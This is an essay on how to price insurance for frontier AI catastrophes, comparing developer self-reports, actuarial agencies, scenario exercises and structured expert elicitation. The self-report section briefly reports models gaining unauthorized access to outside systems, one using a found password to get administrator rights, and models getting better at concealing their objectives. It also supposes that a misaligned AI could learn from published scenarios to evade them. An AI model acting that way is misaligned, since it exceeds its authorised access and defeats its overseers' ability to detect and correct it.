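# Who should set premiums for AI catastrophe risk: agencies, expert panels, markets and auditors

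## What a catastrophe premium is and why developers' own risk reports cannot set it

A catastrophe premium is the price of insurance against a rare and very large loss. Insurers have charged such premiums for earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents for decades. Some writers on AI policy want to extend the practice to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insurer, or more likely a state, would pay if a model caused damage on a national scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. Each developer would pay a premium in advance, based on the danger it creates.

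Someone has to put a number on that danger. In ordinary insurance, much of the information comes from the customer. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beyond the Policy*, the customer gives the insurer a premium and the facts it needs to assess the risk, in exchange for the insurer's pledge. A home insurer can often catch a customer who distorts those facts, because it knows a great deal about houses. No frontier model has yet caused a loss on the scale at issue here. The developer has the most information about the risk, and its own premium depends on the estimate.

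### From a probability to a price

An actuary begins with the pure premium, which is the policy's expected yearly payout, or the probability of a loss times the amount paid. If one factory in 200 burns down each year and the policy pays $1 million when it does, the pure premium is $5,000. An insurer that charged only this would soon fail, so it adds loadings for expenses, the capital it must hold against a bad year, and volatility. Sometimes it also adds a loading for ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself.

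Customers differ in size, so the insurer needs an exposure base, a measurable quantity to which it applies its rate. Insurers use payroll for workplace injuries and reactor output for nuclear accidents. For AI, the usual candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Covers for very large losses come in layers. A layer is the band of losses that one cover pays for, such as everything between $10 billion and $110 billion. In this example, the developer or its ordinary insurers bear the first $10 billion, and nobody has promised to pay for losses above $110 billion. If X is the total loss in billions of dollars, the layer pays min(max(X − 10, 0), 100) billion dollars.

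Suppose a state sells this $100 billion layer, and any event that triggers it also exhausts it. The pure premium is then the yearly probability of such an event times $100 billion, so each 0.1 percentage point of probability adds $100 million to the annual premium. Suppose also that five estimators study the same developer and reach five different probabilities.

| Yearly probability | One event in | Pure premium per year | Chance of ten years without an event |
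|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | $10 million | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | $100 million | 99.0% |
| 0.3% | 333 years | $300 million | 97.0% |
| 1% | 100 years | $1 billion | 90.4% |
| 3% | 33 years | $3 billion | 73.7% |

The highest of these premiums is 300 times the lowest, before any loading and before anyone has tried to combine the five figures into one. A price-setter would also have to estimate severity as well as frequency, which the example leaves out, because a real event might cost $30 billion and use up only a fifth of the layer.

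A price that follows risk gives the developer a reason to reduce it. Say the true figure is 1% and better safeguards would bring it down to 0.3%. The pure premium falls by $700 million a year, and the safeguards pay for themselves if they cost less than that. Under a flat charge they would save the developer nothing. (The incentive stops at the top of the layer, though. Protection against a trillion-dollar disaster earns no more credit than protection against a $110 billion one.)

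Having one insurer cover everybody brings a further gain. LawAI, a legal research institute, illustrates this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little reason to care about that, but an insurer of the whole neighbourhood captures most of the benefit. Safety research is similar, because one developer pays for it and the others can copy the result.

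### Why past losses give no answer

Insurers usually estimate a pure premium by adding up past claims and dividing by the number of policy-years that produced them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the textbook conditions for an insurable risk, which include many similar, independent customers and a calculable chance of loss. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to insure. They use similar methods, and each year they sell a product unlike last year's.

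The last column of the table shows that a clean record would prove little. Ten years without an event are almost certain if the yearly probability is 0.1%, and still about 90% likely if it is 1%, so an insurer would learn almost nothing from them about which premium to charge. It would need roughly 300 event-free years to reject the 1% figure with 95% confidence. Counting five developers separately would cut the wait to 60 years, but only if their failures are independent, and the models in question would be long obsolete by then.

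Insurance against cyberattacks began with a similar lack of history. The news site Semafor reports that insurers suffered massive losses in the 2010s, then raised premiums and narrowed their cover. Trout gives a more favorable account, finding that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their 2017 premiums in claims, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together cost insurers about $3 billion that year. In either account, insurers could learn because claims arrived every year. But even that history can become outdated, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about frequency now that AI systems may lower the barriers to effective attacks.

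Insurers facing a new risk like to sell small policies and wait for data. With catastrophes they cannot wait, and Trout observes that they tend to leave the market instead, as they did with terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Insurers have started to do something similar with AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing a report in The Information.

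### Losses too large for the insurance market

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told its future shareholders much the same in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of a stock market listing. The company warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that insurers might also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*), and that the policies it already holds "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic's insurance did not even fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s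 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), a sum equal to 1.5% of the example layer.

A company going public has a legal motive to warn of every risk, since it is harder to sue over a risk the company has disclosed. But outside estimates support Anthropic's warning. Trout estimated that any one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover, and that the surplus of all American property and liability insurers, the capital behind every policy they write, is about $1.1 trillion. The $100 billion layer is five times the first figure and 9% of the second. From conversations with insurers, he expected a few to sell AI catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a steep annual price of 6 to 10% of the limit, and he expected cover to run out much beyond $500 million.

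### Trout's mandatory indemnity

A layer of this size therefore falls to the state. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) sets out how a state might charge for covering it. Cristian Trout, who was an independent researcher when he wrote the paper and now works for an AI underwriting firm, proposes an indemnity, a promise by the government to pay losses for which a developer would otherwise be liable. He prefers this to government reinsurance because the state deals directly with the company that creates the risk.

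Every developer that trains a model above a certain level of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms, which a government agency would estimate. The developer pays a fee for each training run, and the fee is a function of that run's effective compute. (The $100 billion example uses a yearly premium instead, which makes it easier to follow a model that stays in use for years.)

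To set the fee, the state needs to estimate the loss from a disaster and its probability. Trout would have an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security judge how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a survey, run perhaps once a year, with questions of the form "For a model trained on compute x, how likely is disaster D within time t?" Experts with no stake in the answer would make up the vast majority of respondents. Insurers and government bodies could join them where they have no conflict of interest. Developers would answer too, because a company that skipped the last survey could not start a new frontier training run. The fee scale would hold until the next survey. Trout would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards truthful reporting.

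Trout argues against having an agency estimate the probabilities as well. He expects this to be expensive, and he doubts that officials could learn as much about the risk as the rich companies they insure. In a survey, a developer can reveal what its secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. In 2025 he added that virtually all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. He seems right about where the experts work, but this is a weaker argument that an agency must remain less informed. An agency with the power to inspect models and the budget to hire from the laboratories would know far more than one that only sends out questionnaires.

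Trout's contrasting example is the American indemnity for nuclear power, under which the government charged each plant a fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor, but could not lower it after the design stage. Better training or maintenance did not change the fee, so Trout concludes that the fee cannot have encouraged care.

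Trout's own scheme is open to the same objection. If experts state one probability for any model trained on compute x, then two developers who use the same compute pay the same fee, however differently they behave, and compute has replaced reactor output as the basis for the fee. Trout does describe the fee as "individualized", but his sample question includes nothing about the individual developer. He concedes part of this in a later article, writing that where insurers can price only by crude and easily verified features, such as the scale of a company's operations, premiums can restrain how much risky activity a company undertakes but may do little to make it more careful. Premiums can reward care only if someone examines the company's internal practices.

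### The self-report problem

The easiest way to set the premium would be for the state to ask each developer for its own probability of catastrophe and multiply it by $100 billion. The argument against this is that the developer knows most about the risk, would pay more if it reported a higher probability, and will not be there to pay after the worst outcomes.

The developer knows the most about the facts, but it is doubtful that it also knows the most about the probabilities. It has the incident logs, the unreleased models and the staff who trained them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to obtain administrator rights. An outsider would struggle to reconstruct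 such an episode without the company's records. But Anthropic also warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline" (quoted by Nolan). The size of the loss also depends on the resilience of power grids and hospitals, and training a model doesn't teach a company much about that. Trout adds that young industries with many start-ups are prone to overconfidence, so even a sincere report may understate the risk.

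If a developer's own report set its premium, the developer would pay more for admitting more risk. On the example layer, a company that believes the yearly risk is 1% but reports 0.1% would save $900 million a year. Developers do admit alarming things today, but doing so does not raise a premium. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%. If the 10% figure covered twenty years, the yearly rate would be about 0.5%, and the premium on the example layer would be some $525 million a year. A developer's candour in a prospectus is therefore a poor guide to how candid it would be if its premium depended on what it disclosed. Readers also disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a commentator on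 AI, finds that it plays the danger down "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else.

The state could seldom punish a low report afterwards, because even if the true annual probability is 1%, no catastrophe occurs in 99 years out of 100. For the threat to outweigh a saving of $900 million, the penalty after an event would have to exceed $900 million divided by 0.01, or $90 billion, so the developer would be handing back nearly the whole layer. The state would also have to prove that the report was a lie, and a single disaster would not be enough proof, because events with a probability of 0.1% sometimes occur.

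A penalty of $90 billion works only on a company that has $90 billion. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay what it owes. In 2025 Trout thought it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might raise more money. He thought it very unlikely that such a liability would trouble Alphabet or Microsoft. His figures for the start-ups are now out of date. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so on paper it could pay for the entire layer. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, and Mills reports that it has warned that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others. If a company were in the middle of a $100 billion disaster, its creditors would probably be paid before its victims.

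The judgment-proof premise is therefore too strong as a claim about every developer and every loss in the layer. It holds for small developers, and for all developers once losses run far beyond $110 billion. After an existential catastrophe the state could not pay either, as Trout acknowledges, so for such events the fee works only as a tax on danger. But even a rich, solvent developer has a reason to underreport its risk, because the indemnity takes the loss off it. It would gain every year from a low report and leave the state to pay for the disaster. Trout's alternative remedy is to leave a developer's answer out when the state calculates that developer's own fee. This removes the developer's motive to understate its own risk but gives it a motive to overstate its rivals'.

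Whoever sets the premium therefore needs the developer's facts but should distrust its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. An outsider has to estimate that probability from the facts, whether it is an agency, a panel of experts, a market or a private auditor.

### Three tests for a price-setter

Accuracy comes first, because even a precise and incorruptible procedure is useless if its number is wrong by a factor of ten. Informed estimates of nuclear risk have differed widely. In the 1970s an official American study put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, while a 1981 analysis of insurers' premiums implied about 1 in 400. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents and near-accidents supported the higher estimate. That review relied on years of experience with many reactors. Frontier AI has no comparable history, so anyone judging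 a price-setter for AI risk must look at its record on other questions.

Resistance to manipulation concerns the estimate's inputs. A developer that can save $900 million a year could spend up to that much on hiding incidents, rehearsing for an inspection or trading in a market whose price feeds into its premium. A method is more resistant the more it costs to move the estimate by, say, half a percentage point, relative to the $500 million that the move is worth.

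Resistance to capture concerns the people who set the premium. Price-setters are captured when their judgement bends towards the interests of those they price or those who control them, which can happen even when the data are accurate. Officials who hope for a job at a laboratory, auditors who want next year's contract and ministers who want the industry to grow can all look at the same evidence, see a range from 0.1% to 1%, and choose 0.1%.

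## An independent actuarial agency that prices losses which have never happened

Governments already employ actuaries to estimate distant and uncertain costs. Britain has had a Government Actuary's Department since 1919, and actuaries in the American health department project the cost of Medicare, the public insurance for the elderly, 75 years ahead. A public actuarial agency for AI would have a legal duty to estimate how much risk each frontier developer imposes on the state's insurance cover. It would be separate from the ministry that pays the claims and from any department whose job is to help the AI industry grow.

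Trout objected that such an agency would cost too much and know too little. The US Treasury already does similar work on a small scale for terrorism, which also has too few past losses to price from, and its experience offers some evidence on both points.

### From a list of disasters to a premium

Insurers price hurricanes with catastrophe models, computer simulations that became standard after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several Florida insurers in 1992. The modeller first invents a set of storms, usually tens of thousands, each with a track and a wind speed, and gives each one a yearly frequency that fits the record of real storms. The modeller then estimates the damage from the wind at each insured address and applies the policy terms, such as deductibles and limits, to find what the insurer would pay. Multiplying each storm's payment by its frequency and adding up the results gives the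 average annual loss, which is the same as the pure premium.

An agency could price the example layer ($10 billion to $110 billion) in the same way. The figures below are invented and show only the arithmetic.

| Event | Yearly frequency | Total loss | Layer pays | Adds to pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack disables a cloud provider | 1 in 50 | $15 billion | $5 billion | $100 million |
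| Power grid fails across several states | 1 in 200 | $60 billion | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Engineered pathogen spreads | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| All three | | | | $450 million |

The agency could double its estimate of the pathogen's damage without changing the premium, because the loss already exhausts the layer. But if the true frequency is ten times the agency's estimate, the premium should rise by $900 million. So for the worst events, frequency matters far more than damage. Hurricane modellers can estimate frequency from more than a century of landfalls, but there is no data on the frequency of AI catastrophes.

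The list of events is the other weak point. An AI system might do harm in a way that nobody has thought of, and an event missing from the list adds nothing to the premium. This is less of a problem for storms, because a storm that nobody has simulated still resembles the simulated ones.

Damage estimates have gaps too, mostly because nobody knows who depends on what. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing underneath. A fault at any of them could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day, yet nobody systematically tracks these dependencies. They also guess that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. (Several of the authors work for companies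 that sell or broker insurance, and would gain from a larger market for it.)

A model of AI catastrophes also has to divide the risk among those who might cause the loss, which hurricane models don't need to do. The state has to charge each developer for its own share of the risk, so the agency must split every frequency in the table among the companies whose systems might cause the event.

### The yearly terrorism data call

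Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers had stopped offering terrorism cover. The program requires commercial insurers to offer it. Once insured losses from terrorism pass $200 million in a year, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly data call, in which insurers report their premiums and exposure and estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack.

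Insurers have had to answer the US Treasury's data call since 2017. The *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) exempts small insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premium. Other small insurers report their premiums but don't estimate losses from the hypothetical attack. Those estimates come from large insurers, foreign insurers that sell specialist cover in the United States, and captives, which are insurers that companies own to insure themselves.

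The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) includes a scenario for large insurers in which terrorists attack cloud computing in two ways. They seize a cargo jet full of fuel as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, damaging eleven data centers and a substation. At the same time, malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider throughout the United States, and service returns in four equal stages, after 18, 36, 72 and 168 hours. The Treasury specifies the coordinates, the force of the explosion (10 tons of TNT) and the share of insured workers who die (40%), so insurers need to work out only the losses. It estimates that a large insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the whole form.

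Insurers' loss estimates for the Ashburn scenario add up to about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it under cyber policies, according to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, came to only $1.5 billion. The Ashburn total could be too high because the Treasury told each insurer to assume that the malware hit whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. If one insurer chose Amazon and another chose Microsoft, the total combines losses from two different disasters. It could also be too low, because it excludes uninsured losses and the Treasury told insurers to leave out ransom payments, fines and most legal liability.

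Most insurers respond when they are required to. Measured by premium, at least 99.7% of large insurers responded in 2026, along with an estimated 85 to 95% of foreign ones. Among small insurers the figure was at least 74.1%, down from 86.4% the year before, but they did not have to estimate losses from a hypothetical attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want to copy the exercise for AI, put the government's spending on the program at $4 million to $7 million a year. This weakens Trout's complaint about cost, although the insurers do most of the work at their own expense.

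The scenarios can reach the scale that matters for AI. Carpenter and his co-authors cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that releases a significant amount of radioactive material and causes more than $240 billion in losses. That is more than twice the program's cap, and it would exhaust the example layer and leave $130 billion in losses above it.

The insurers' 90 hours of work on the data call yield only the size of a loss, because the Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is. The size alone is not enough to set a premium. If the example layer covered the Ashburn attack, it would pay $4.6 billion, and the pure premium would be $46 million if such an attack comes once in 100 years but $4.6 million if it comes once in 1,000.

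The Treasury does not need a probability because it charges no premium in advance. It would pay about $4.8 billion of the Ashburn losses and afterwards recover 140% of that sum through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. An AI indemnity that charges developers according to risk has to set its premiums before any loss occurs.

For cyberattacks, the Treasury goes further and uses a simulation tool. It ran 10,000 simulations of a self-spreading ransomware attack on a synthetic version of 61 insurers' policies. The average annual loss was $238.9 million, rising to $3.29 billion in the 1-in-100-year case and $49.21 billion in the 1-in-1,000-year case. An agency would need figures in this form. However, the tool's builders supplied the attack frequencies, and the insurers' data improve only the estimate of damage.

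### The proposal to copy it for AI

In a proposal published in August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the government write a detailed AI catastrophe scenario each year and require insurers to estimate the losses. This would build up a library of scenarios and a group of people practised in estimating such losses. They compare this with the scenario exercises run by Lloyd's of London, which drew 57 underwriting firms in 2023. More than 700 insurers took part in the Treasury's data call in 2017.

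They acknowledge an objection about feasibility. The Treasury's scenarios are local and self-contained, whereas an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, so an exercise large enough to capture it might look little like the current one. They answer that insurers already estimate the kinds of damage that biological weapons and cyberattacks cause, in cases where AI plays no part. They add that nobody can know what is plausible without testing scenarios, and that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001 but now thrives. They also argue that any new policy on frontier AI would have to grow in scale, and that this one would cost little to start.

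The point about damage is persuasive, since a power cut does much the same harm to a hospital whoever causes it. The terrorism comparison is weaker because that market relies on a federal promise to pay most of the largest losses. The US Treasury reports that stakeholders credit the program for the availability of cover. Insurers have earned roughly $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, which shows that they are willing to sell the cover but is little evidence of whether they have priced it correctly.

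Carpenter and his co-authors also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An exercise that collects only loss sizes cannot do this, because it would record a trillion-dollar loss from an absurd scenario without accounting for how unlikely that scenario is.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury could take a smaller step, without a new program, by choosing AI-enabled terrorism as the scenario one year. This would cover misuse by people but probably not accidents or a system acting on its own, because the law defines terrorism as an act by individuals who mean to coerce the public or the government. The existing program expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

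### Dark Speculation: adding the probabilities

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller scheme in which underwriters estimate frequency as well as damage. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. No one can price an event in the third group, but writing a scenario moves it into the second, where someone can try.

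An agency writes a detailed story about a loss that has never happened, and a separate community of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency combines their figures with those for real events, publishes the result and writes another story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people on the New York subway.

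The mathematics is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss Z drawn from some distribution. If N events occur in a year, the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. When the average loss is ξ, the expected yearly total is λξ. Writing O for observed events and I for imagined ones, the agency's estimate is

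λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I.

The paper compares the agency with an analyst who does no organized speculation. The analyst counts every observed event but only a fraction π of the imagined risk, so their estimate is (1 − π)λ_I ξ_I lower than the agency's. Suppose observed kinds of event cost an average of $50 million a year, and the underwriters expect imagined kinds once in 200 years at $80 billion each, which adds $400 million a year. The agency would estimate $450 million a year. An analyst who relied only on history (π = 0) would estimate $50 million, and one who counted a quarter of the imagined risk would estimate $150 million.

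This result is nearly true by construction, because leaving a positive number out of a sum always makes the sum smaller. The $450 million is the better estimate only if "once in 200 years" is roughly right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about damage but assume that these average out to zero, adding noise but no bias. Underwriters who read the same story and share the same blind spots could easily all err in the same direction. The model does show that a premium based only on history treats every unprecedented event as impossible, which is plainly wrong for AI.

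The proposal would keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. A writer's job is to make a disaster vivid, and a writer who has spent months on one may come to believe in it. Underwriters with no stake in the story can say that it would almost never happen. In the model, a sceptical community lowers the estimate for a very unlikely disaster, while an anxious one can push the total over the threshold at which a regulator would ban the technology. Independence therefore helps only if the underwriters are good at judging probability, and so far the data call has given them practice only in judging damage.

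Detailed stories also make a premium hard to set, because the chance that terrorists explode a cargo jet over those exact coordinates in Ashburn at 11 a.m. is practically zero. The agency needs the frequency of the whole category of attacks that the story represents, and it has to define its categories so that they don't overlap, or it will charge for the same danger twice. Small differences in those definitions could change the premium by hundreds of millions of dollars.

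The paper lists other weaknesses. The model treats each attack as independent, but real attacks tend to cluster after someone discovers a new vulnerability. Terrorists might learn from published scenarios. So might a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from its developer's, which could then avoid the misbehaviour that people have already imagined. The paper concludes that some scenarios should stay secret, though secrecy makes the estimates harder to check.

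### Keeping the agency independent

Regulatory capture is unusually dangerous here because it could not be detected from the agency's results. The agency could charge a tenth of the right premium and still go decades without a catastrophe, whereas a food or aircraft regulator that becomes too lenient will eventually face a visible run of accidents.

The argument for separating the agency from anyone who promotes the AI industry comes from nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress split it up because few people trusted one body to do both.

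Medicare offers a warning about putting actuaries under the officials whose plans they cost. In 2003 its chief actuary, Richard Foster, estimated that a proposed drug benefit would cost more than $500 billion over ten years, while Congress was working from a figure of about $400 billion. The head of the Medicare agency threatened to dismiss him if he gave Congress his numbers, and Congress passed the law without them. An AI actuary would need a long fixed term and a legal duty to publish the estimate before ministers see it. (How far American courts would let Congress protect such an official from dismissal is uncertain.)

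Political pressure can keep premiums below the true risk even when an agency has estimated it well. In 2012 Congress voted to move federal flood insurance premiums towards the true risk, but homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress undid much of the reform. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the flood program's debt. Frontier AI developers could also resist higher premiums. They are fewer than homeowners but much richer, and they can threaten to move abroad.

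Outsiders can also influence the agency through its funding. If legislators vote on the budget every year, they can punish the agency for an estimate they dislike. If the budget rises with premiums, the agency gains money by exaggerating its estimates. A levy on training compute at a rate fixed in law avoids both problems, although a handful of companies would still pay for the entire agency and would lobby over the rate.

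Staffing the agency is harder. If Trout is right that nearly all the expertise is inside the industry, the agency will have to recruit from the developers, and its staff will have only a few employers to choose from if they want to return to frontier work. The law could make recruits sell their shares and wait two years before joining a company whose premiums they had set. Stricter rules would protect better against conflicts of interest but would put off many of the people best able to do the work.

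The agency must also be able to demand data. The Treasury compels insurers to provide what they know about damage, but an AI agency would need data from developers about incidents, safeguards and unreleased models. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers can ever be persuaded to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The Treasury eases insurers' worries by having an outside firm collect the data and pass it on in aggregated or anonymous form. This works with hundreds of insurers, but with five developers everyone would know whose incident it was.

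### Florida's hurricane commission

Publishing the agency's model would let outsiders find its errors, but it could also reveal trade secrets and show developers which inputs to make look better. Florida faced a similar conflict over hurricane models, which belong to private firms. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose members include actuaries and academic experts in meteorology, statistics, engineering and computing. The commission publishes standards, and a team of specialists visits each modelling firm to inspect code and data that are not public. Insurers that use a model to justify their hurricane rates must use one the commission has accepted.

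This stops a modelling firm from quietly adjusting its model to please the insurers that buy it. The commission also requires modellers to use the long-term storm record. In 2006 the firm RMS, drawing on a small panel of hurricane scientists, introduced a five-year outlook that raised expected losses by about 40% across Florida and nearby coasts, but models for Florida rate filings kept using long-term frequencies. No hurricane then struck Florida until 2016, which made the commission's caution look justified, though one decade is weak evidence about a long-run rate.

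An AI commission could copy Florida's inspections and confidential access to code. But Florida's standards get most of their force from checking frequencies against the storm record, and an AI commission would have no such record. Florida's commission doesn't settle on one number either, because the models it accepts give different answers and an insurer can choose among them. The legislature has also capped yearly rate increases at Citizens, the state-backed insurer, so customers' premiums may not match even a carefully vetted estimate of risk.

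### The OECD's country-risk experts

Governments that insure their exporters against unpaid foreign bills have a motive to charge too little, because cheap cover helps those exporters win contracts. Members of an export-credit agreement under the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have therefore applied minimum premiums since 1999. A statistical model scores each country on its payment record and its financial and economic condition. Experts from the members' export-credit agencies then adjust the score for politics and anything else the model misses, and choose a category from 0 to 7 by consensus. Higher categories carry higher minimum premiums.

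The agreement stops members from undercutting one another by declaring a risky customer safe. A similar minimum premium for AI would stop governments from attracting laboratories with cheap indemnities. Requiring consensus also prevents any one government from lowering a rating by itself.

The experts still work for governments that want exports, so the system restrains each member better than it restrains all of them together. If every government wanted its AI industry to grow, their experts could agree on a low floor without breaking any rule. Outsiders would struggle to object, because the OECD publishes the categories but keeps the details of the model and the discussions confidential. The model also relies on decades of records of countries paying or failing to pay their debts, and AI has no equivalent. The floor binds only those who accept it. China, one of the largest export lenders,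 has stayed outside the agreement, and an AI floor without China would not cover some of the leading developers.

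## Drawing probabilities from an expert panel

An actuarial agency can estimate the damage from an AI catastrophe, but it has no past catastrophes from which to calculate how often they occur. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and food-safety officials often have the same problem. They address it by questioning experts under fixed rules, a practice known as structured expert elicitation.

An expert elicitation is much stricter than an opinion survey. A pollster might ask a thousand AI researchers for the chance of a catastrophe and publish the average. Respondents choose whether to reply, each may have a different disaster in mind, and nobody checks how well they estimate probabilities. The organisers of an elicitation recruit a small panel and define the event precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. They ask for ranges as well as best guesses, record the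 reasons, and decide in advance how to combine the answers. To price the $100 billion example layer, they might ask in how many of 1,000 years like the next one this developer's systems would cause losses above $10 billion.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one of the best-known procedures, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts answer the target questions, which nobody can check, along with seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For one seed question in an American exercise on food poisoning, experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

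For every question, an expert gives three numbers: a median, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten will fall outside the range, and the rest will split evenly around the median. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as far through bad luck. For N seed questions it is

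P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)).

Here pᵢ are the expected shares of true answers in the four intervals (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), sᵢ are the actual shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. On ten seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss one true answer scores about 0.68. If the misses are split evenly above and below the ranges, an expert with four misses scores 0.10 and one with six scores 0.002.

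An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. The score changes slowly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that doubling it takes ranges roughly half as wide. The expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The expert with four misses would need nearly seven times the information score of the expert with one miss to earn the same weight.

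### Tests against equal weights

The simplest alternative is to weight every expert equally, which requires no seed questions and avoids offending anyone. In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, and judged them by Cooke's own measure.

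Cooke and his co-authors answered the first objection by testing the weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. They used 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. In a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights on eight, scored the result on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on Cooke's score, which multiplies calibration by information. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly worse (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights), so a user who cared only about calibration would have preferred equal weights.

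Researchers also disagree about whether ten questions are enough to distinguish a good expert from a lucky one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that chance could not produce differences as large as the real ones. Both findings can be true, because a short test can identify a very poor expert even if it can't rank two decent ones.

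The same data support asking experts for ranges. The average of 48 experts' best guesses for the salmonella question was 533, while combining their full distributions gave a median close to 200. Over 570 predictions, the errors from averaging best guesses were typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with performance weights.

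An organiser cannot use experts' CVs in place of the test. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Cooke (2025) also found, in *Wisdom or Madness*, that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs.

All this evidence concerns quantities that someone could look up, such as contaminated samples. It leaves open whether anyone can tell a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. (Forecasters' record on AI in particular is a separate matter.)

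### Estimating twice

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one.

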